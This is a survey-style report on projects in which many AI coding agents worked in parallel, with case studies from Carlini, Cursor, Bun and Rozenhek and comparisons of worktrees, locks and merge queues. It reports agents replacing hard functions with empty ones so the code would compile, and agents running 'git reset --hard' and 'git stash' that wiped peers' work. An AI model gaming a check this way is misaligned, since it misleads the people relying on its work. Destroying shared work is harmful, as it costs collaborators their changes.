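Only one agent used that playbook, but if several had read it, their performance would probably have declined together. A supervisor would easily have noticed the final collapse, but could easily have mistaken the early decline for a run of difficult tasks. Restoring an earlier version of the playbook would repair it for every agent at once, but would also remove any useful lessons added since. Giving each agent its own playbook would prevent bad lessons from spreading between agents, but also good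 ones.

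## Case reports: projects built by many isolated agents

Some developers have published accounts of running dozens or hundreds of agents on one project for days or weeks. These runs are larger and longer than any of the experiments, and the accounts describe what the person in charge did when the agents got stuck.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described having Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

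Sixteen agents worked at once, each repeating the same cycle:

1. A new session starts in a fresh container and copies the project from a central git repository.
2. The agent picks a task and claims it by adding a text file to a shared folder, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts only one claim and the other agent has to pick something else.
3. The agent does the work, merges the other agents' latest changes into its copy and sends the result to the central repository.
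4. It deletes its claim, and the loop starts a new session.

No agent led the team, and the agents could communicate only through files in the repository. Over two weeks they ran nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, and wrote a C compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

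Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them without Carlini's help. Carlini does not report how often they made mistakes in doing so. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and bad merges may have caused some of these failures. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests for new commits.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. While hundreds of tests were failing, the agents could divide the work by each picking a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile.

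### Sixteen agents on one bug

This arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, where sixteen agents made no more progress than one. Compiling the kernel was one large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes.

The bug was a common cause, since any agent working alone would have hit it. Overwriting the fixes was interference. The project was also saturated, because it had only one available task for 16 agents. Carlini does not explain why the claim files failed to prevent the duplication. They may have failed because a claim covers only a task's name, and agents may give the same failure different names before they know its cause.

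Separate containers could not help with a bug in shared code, and a different base model would probably have hit it too.

Carlini solved this by giving each agent a different part of the kernel to test. A compiler translates each source file separately, so one program can combine files compiled by different compilers. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program could switch more of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down the source.

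Before the change, all the agents had the same bug. A made-up example shows why the change leads them to mostly different ones. Suppose that 40 kernel files each expose a different bug, and that each agent tests a random 5% of all the files. On average, an agent will find two of the bugs (40 × 0.05), and two agents will have only 0.1 bugs in common (40 × 0.05²).

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and random selection is bad at finding these pairs. A random 5% of the files includes both members of a given pair only once in 400 tries. Even then, splitting the selection in half may put one file in each half, in which case both halves will pass. Carlini therefore also needed delta debugging, which removes files from a failing set as long as the failure remains, leaving only the files needed to cause it.

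The agents kept the same model and containers throughout, and only the division of work changed. One change to the test program freed all 16 agents, as in the favourable case where a single repair is enough. But the change relied on GCC, a finished program that does the same job as the one the agents were writing, and a team building something new usually has no such reference.

### Locks and planners at Cursor

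Cursor, which makes a code editor for working with agents, had much less success with claims. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin of Cursor reported that 20 agents coordinating through a shared file did only as much work as two or three. An agent had to lock the file before updating it, and the agents spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or never released it.

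Cursor's system probably differed from Carlini's in what an agent had to lock. Carlini's agents created a separate lock file for each task, so they blocked each other only when they tried to take the same task. At Cursor, agents with unrelated tasks had to wait for the same file.

Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Giving agents different roles worked better. Planners divided the project into tasks, and each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. Agents organized this way wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Hundreds of workers sent changes to the same branch with few conflicts.

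In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that each worker had its own copy of the repository and that the final system ran for a week without human intervention. An earlier version had an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everything, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it.

Lin also tried requiring the code to be completely correct before every commit. A single typo could then stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's work. This resembled the kernel problem, but Lin responded differently, by allowing small errors to remain for a while on the assumption that some agent would soon fix them. Lin recommends a final round of repairs before release. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady but gives no figure. Tolerating errors was easier because nobody outside the company was meant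 to use the browser.

Unclear instructions affected the whole project. The agents were told only to implement the web's specifications, so they spent their time on features that hardly anyone uses. Lin also blames the original specification for the first version's design, which could not grow into a full browser.

Lin's third report, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares an old and a new version of the system on the same task, with the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. The table shows the two runs in which every agent used Grok 4.5.

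| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Just under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system made about 68,000 commits, with roughly one conflict per commit. Lin puts the new system's commit rate at about a seventieth of the old one's, which would give around 2,000 commits in four hours if the rate stayed constant. The new system may therefore still have had one conflict for every two commits. Most of the reduction in conflicts came from making far fewer changes, since many of the old system's changes had been wasted work.

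Several things had changed at once. Planners could no longer leave the same design decision to two different groups, a practice that had earlier led to three separate SQL packages. The system now broke up files that had grown too large. A neutral agent now resolved merge conflicts, because workers tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to give up their own. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves. The later report is more convincing because it describes how workers failed, and it raises the question of how well Carlini's agents resolved their conflicts.

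Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73–85% of a hidden test suite within four hours, while the old one passed 11–77%. Lin apparently ran each combination once per system, on a task chosen because the old system had struggled with it. The results are good evidence that organisation matters, but they do not show which change helped most. For example, some of the reviewing agents ran on different models, and Lin suspects that combining different kinds of review helped a lot, but did not test the system without it.

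### Porting Bun with 64 agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript runtime Bun, supervised agents in translating its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran mostly on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then ran a trial on three files before agents started on all 1,448.

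Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to disrupt each other because they shared a working folder. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside every uncommitted change in the folder, including other agents' work. Another ran `git reset --hard`, which discards such changes. Sumner could not give every agent its own working folder (a Git worktree) because that many copies of the large repository would have filled the disk. Sumner banned the dangerous commands and later used four worktrees with 16 agents in each. Within a worktree, only instructions and the division of files kept agents from interfering with each other.

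When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a program sorted them into lists by package and file. Agents worked on the errors in groups of four. One agent fixed them, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the corrections. The system ran the compiler only at the start of each round so that agents wouldn't interfere with each other.

Many agents received the same instruction to get the code to compile, and misread it as permission to replace difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

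Instructions were not enough to stop the test suite from overloading the machine. Some tests used up all its network connections, and others started about 10,000 processes. Sumner used the operating system to limit each run's memory and processing time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Separate worktrees did not prevent these failures because the runs still shared one machine.

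Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000, and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. Sumner spent most of the 11 days supervising the agents, which meant reading their output and, on finding a problem, changing the process that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. At most four of these processes ran at once, so a fan-out of 64 overstates how much Sumner had to supervise at one time.

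The rewrite passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, but it introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did). Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and updated a list. Rust omits such checks from the version users receive, so the update disappeared too. The tests and two reviewing agents had missed all 19 regressions. The reviewers also ran on Claude, so they may have shared the author's blind spots, but Sumner did not compare them with reviewers on another company's model.

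### Five agents and no merge conflicts

A smaller project shows more clearly where the supervisor's time goes. The developer Aviad Rozenhek had five agents improve the tests for a video-moderation system and assigned each one separate files or sections of files. All five sets of changes merged without a conflict, but Rozenhek reports in *Zero-Conflict Architecture* that integration still took six hours. The last column of the table applies the earlier test for interference.

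| Activity | Minutes | Caused by another agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Git operations | 30 | Not a fault |
| Running tests | 30 | Not a fault |
| Fixing code that used the wrong names for existing features | 120 | No |
| Fixing tests that another agent's change had broken | 60 | Yes |
| Dealing with tests for features that did not exist | 30 | No |
| Fixing tests that failed intermittently | 90 | Unclear |

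Only one hour was clearly spent on interference, after one agent changed the system's priority order while three of another agent's tests still checked for the old one. At least two and a half hours were spent on mistakes that the agents would also have made working alone. File ownership could not have prevented those mistakes, and it did not prevent the conflict over the priority order.

That hour is one of the few published figures for how long a clash takes to resolve, and it is six times the ten minutes assumed for R in the capacity example. However, agents did much of this debugging, so the supervisor spent less than the full hour on it. In *The Reality of "Autonomous" Multi-Agent Development*, Rozenhek gives the human time spent on the whole project as about six hours in one passage and eight in another. That time included telling an agent when to merge each branch, installing software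 more than ten times and correcting false assumptions about the code.

An agent ran more than 7,000 random scenarios and reported that they all passed. The tests had missed that the system was making 12 times as many checks as it needed. Rozenhek, the supervisor, uncovered this by asking why the system was using so much of its budget.

### Why these projects are unusual

All of these projects had exceptionally good tests or work that was easy to divide. The compiler's agents could use established test suites, and the Bun team already had more than 60,000 tests. Cursor chose a database with millions of test queries, although its agents never saw them. Rozenhek deliberately picked tasks that had few files in common. Compilers seem to be a popular choice for the same reason. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another compiler, which agents built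 in 1,019 sessions over 123 hours and which passed all 220 cases in one public test suite.

Good tests raise activity time, so one person probably could not manage as many agents on a project with weak tests as on these projects. The work of preparing the tests is also easy to overlook, since Bun's developers had written theirs over several years.

People choose which projects to write about, and successful ones make better articles. Anthropic and Cursor also sell the tools they describe. Their accounts of false starts are more trustworthy than their reports of overall results, because they had less reason to publicise the false starts.

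Apart from Cursor's comparison of its two systems, none of these projects had a control. Carlini did not repeat the compiler project with one agent or with a mixture of models. Rozenhek's claim that file ownership saved about ten hours of resolving conflicts is a guess about what would have happened without it. Lines of code are a poor substitute for a control, since in one pair of Cursor's database runs, the old system wrote 64,305 lines to pass the same tests that the new system passed with 9,908.

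### Worktrees, containers, locks, ownership and queues

Each mechanism in these projects prevents a different kind of clash. None of the projects used a standard merge queue, which tests each finished branch against the latest main version before merging it, one branch at a time.

| Mechanism | What it prevents | What it leaves | Supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worktrees | Agents overwriting each other's unfinished edits | Conflicts at merging; shared databases and network ports | Keeping track of several branches |
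| Containers | The same, plus most clashes between running programs | Conflicts at merging; shared accounts and outside services | More setup |
| Task locks | Two agents taking the same task | Different tasks that change the same code | Clearing abandoned locks |
| File ownership | Textual conflicts | Build and semantic conflicts | Planning before the agents start |
| Merge queue | Merging changes that fail tests with the latest version | Faults that the tests miss; waiting | Sorting out rejected changes |

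Two controlled studies tested how much worktrees help. In both, a managing agent divided a project among several other agents, which either worked in separate worktrees or shared one folder with instructions not to interfere with each other. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Sonnet 4.6 for this comparison. The scores are out of 100.

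| Task and study | One agent | Shared folder | Worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building Python libraries (Geng and Neubig) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Reproducing research papers (Geng and Neubig) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Building Python libraries (Liu and colleagues) | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 |

Worktrees helped most with research papers, where the managing agent had to work out the project's structure itself. For Python libraries, where the existing files already showed how to divide the work, results vary between studies and the differences are small. Worktrees seem most useful when the work is poorly divided.

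With Sonnet 4.5, Geng and Neubig's four agents also took more than twice as long as one agent to build the libraries and cost about four times as much. The agents worked in parallel, but the system merged and tested their changes one at a time. The score was lower with eight agents than with four.

Liu and colleagues propose checking for clashes earlier. In their system, agents share a folder, and the software rejects an agent's edit if any file that agent has read has since changed. The agent then gets the new version and tries again. This raised the library score to 82.5 with Sonnet 4.6. The system also beat worktrees with two other models, but with those models it scored lower than a single agent. The average score kept rising as agents were added, up to eight, perhaps because agents dealt with each clash while still working on the code.

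Worktrees share more than many developers expect. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a supervisor tells Claude Code not to ask again before running a certain command, that permission usually applies in every worktree of the repository. This saves time, but one careless approval affects every agent. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends giving each worktree its own test database and range of network ports. CooperBench's paired agents showed that even containers do not guarantee compatible work. Separate copies can also confuse the supervisor, and one developer interviewed by Long and colleagues used only one branch at a time for that reason.

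Locks can prevent agents from duplicating each other's work. Sarkar (2026, *Before the Pull Request*) tested a system that records agents' claims on tasks inside git. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and the amount of useful work more than tripled. Sarkar also found that a tracker kept in an ordinary file lost some claims when several agents wrote to it at once.

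File ownership moves much of the supervisor's work to the start of the project. In *Parallel AI Development*, Rozenhek's instructions for repeating the five-agent project allow three to six hours for analysis and planning. Dividing the files without considering their dependencies can waste that effort. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), splitting work by file raised costs by 60% on one set of tasks without improving the results. Giving closely connected files to the same agent improved quality, speed and cost.

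A merge queue can become a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did, if every change has to wait for one slow check. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that uses a simpler version, giving each task its own worktree and locking the repository only during a merge. This stops merges from interfering with each other, but somebody still has to resolve the conflicts.

An agent can do some of that work. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents were given contradictory requests. Using a model instead of an ordinary git merge to reconcile their changes raised the success rate only from 14% to 16% when neither agent knew about the other, and from 18% to 26% when both did. A supervisor will therefore usually still have to step in when agents choose incompatible designs, even if a separate agent handles the merging.
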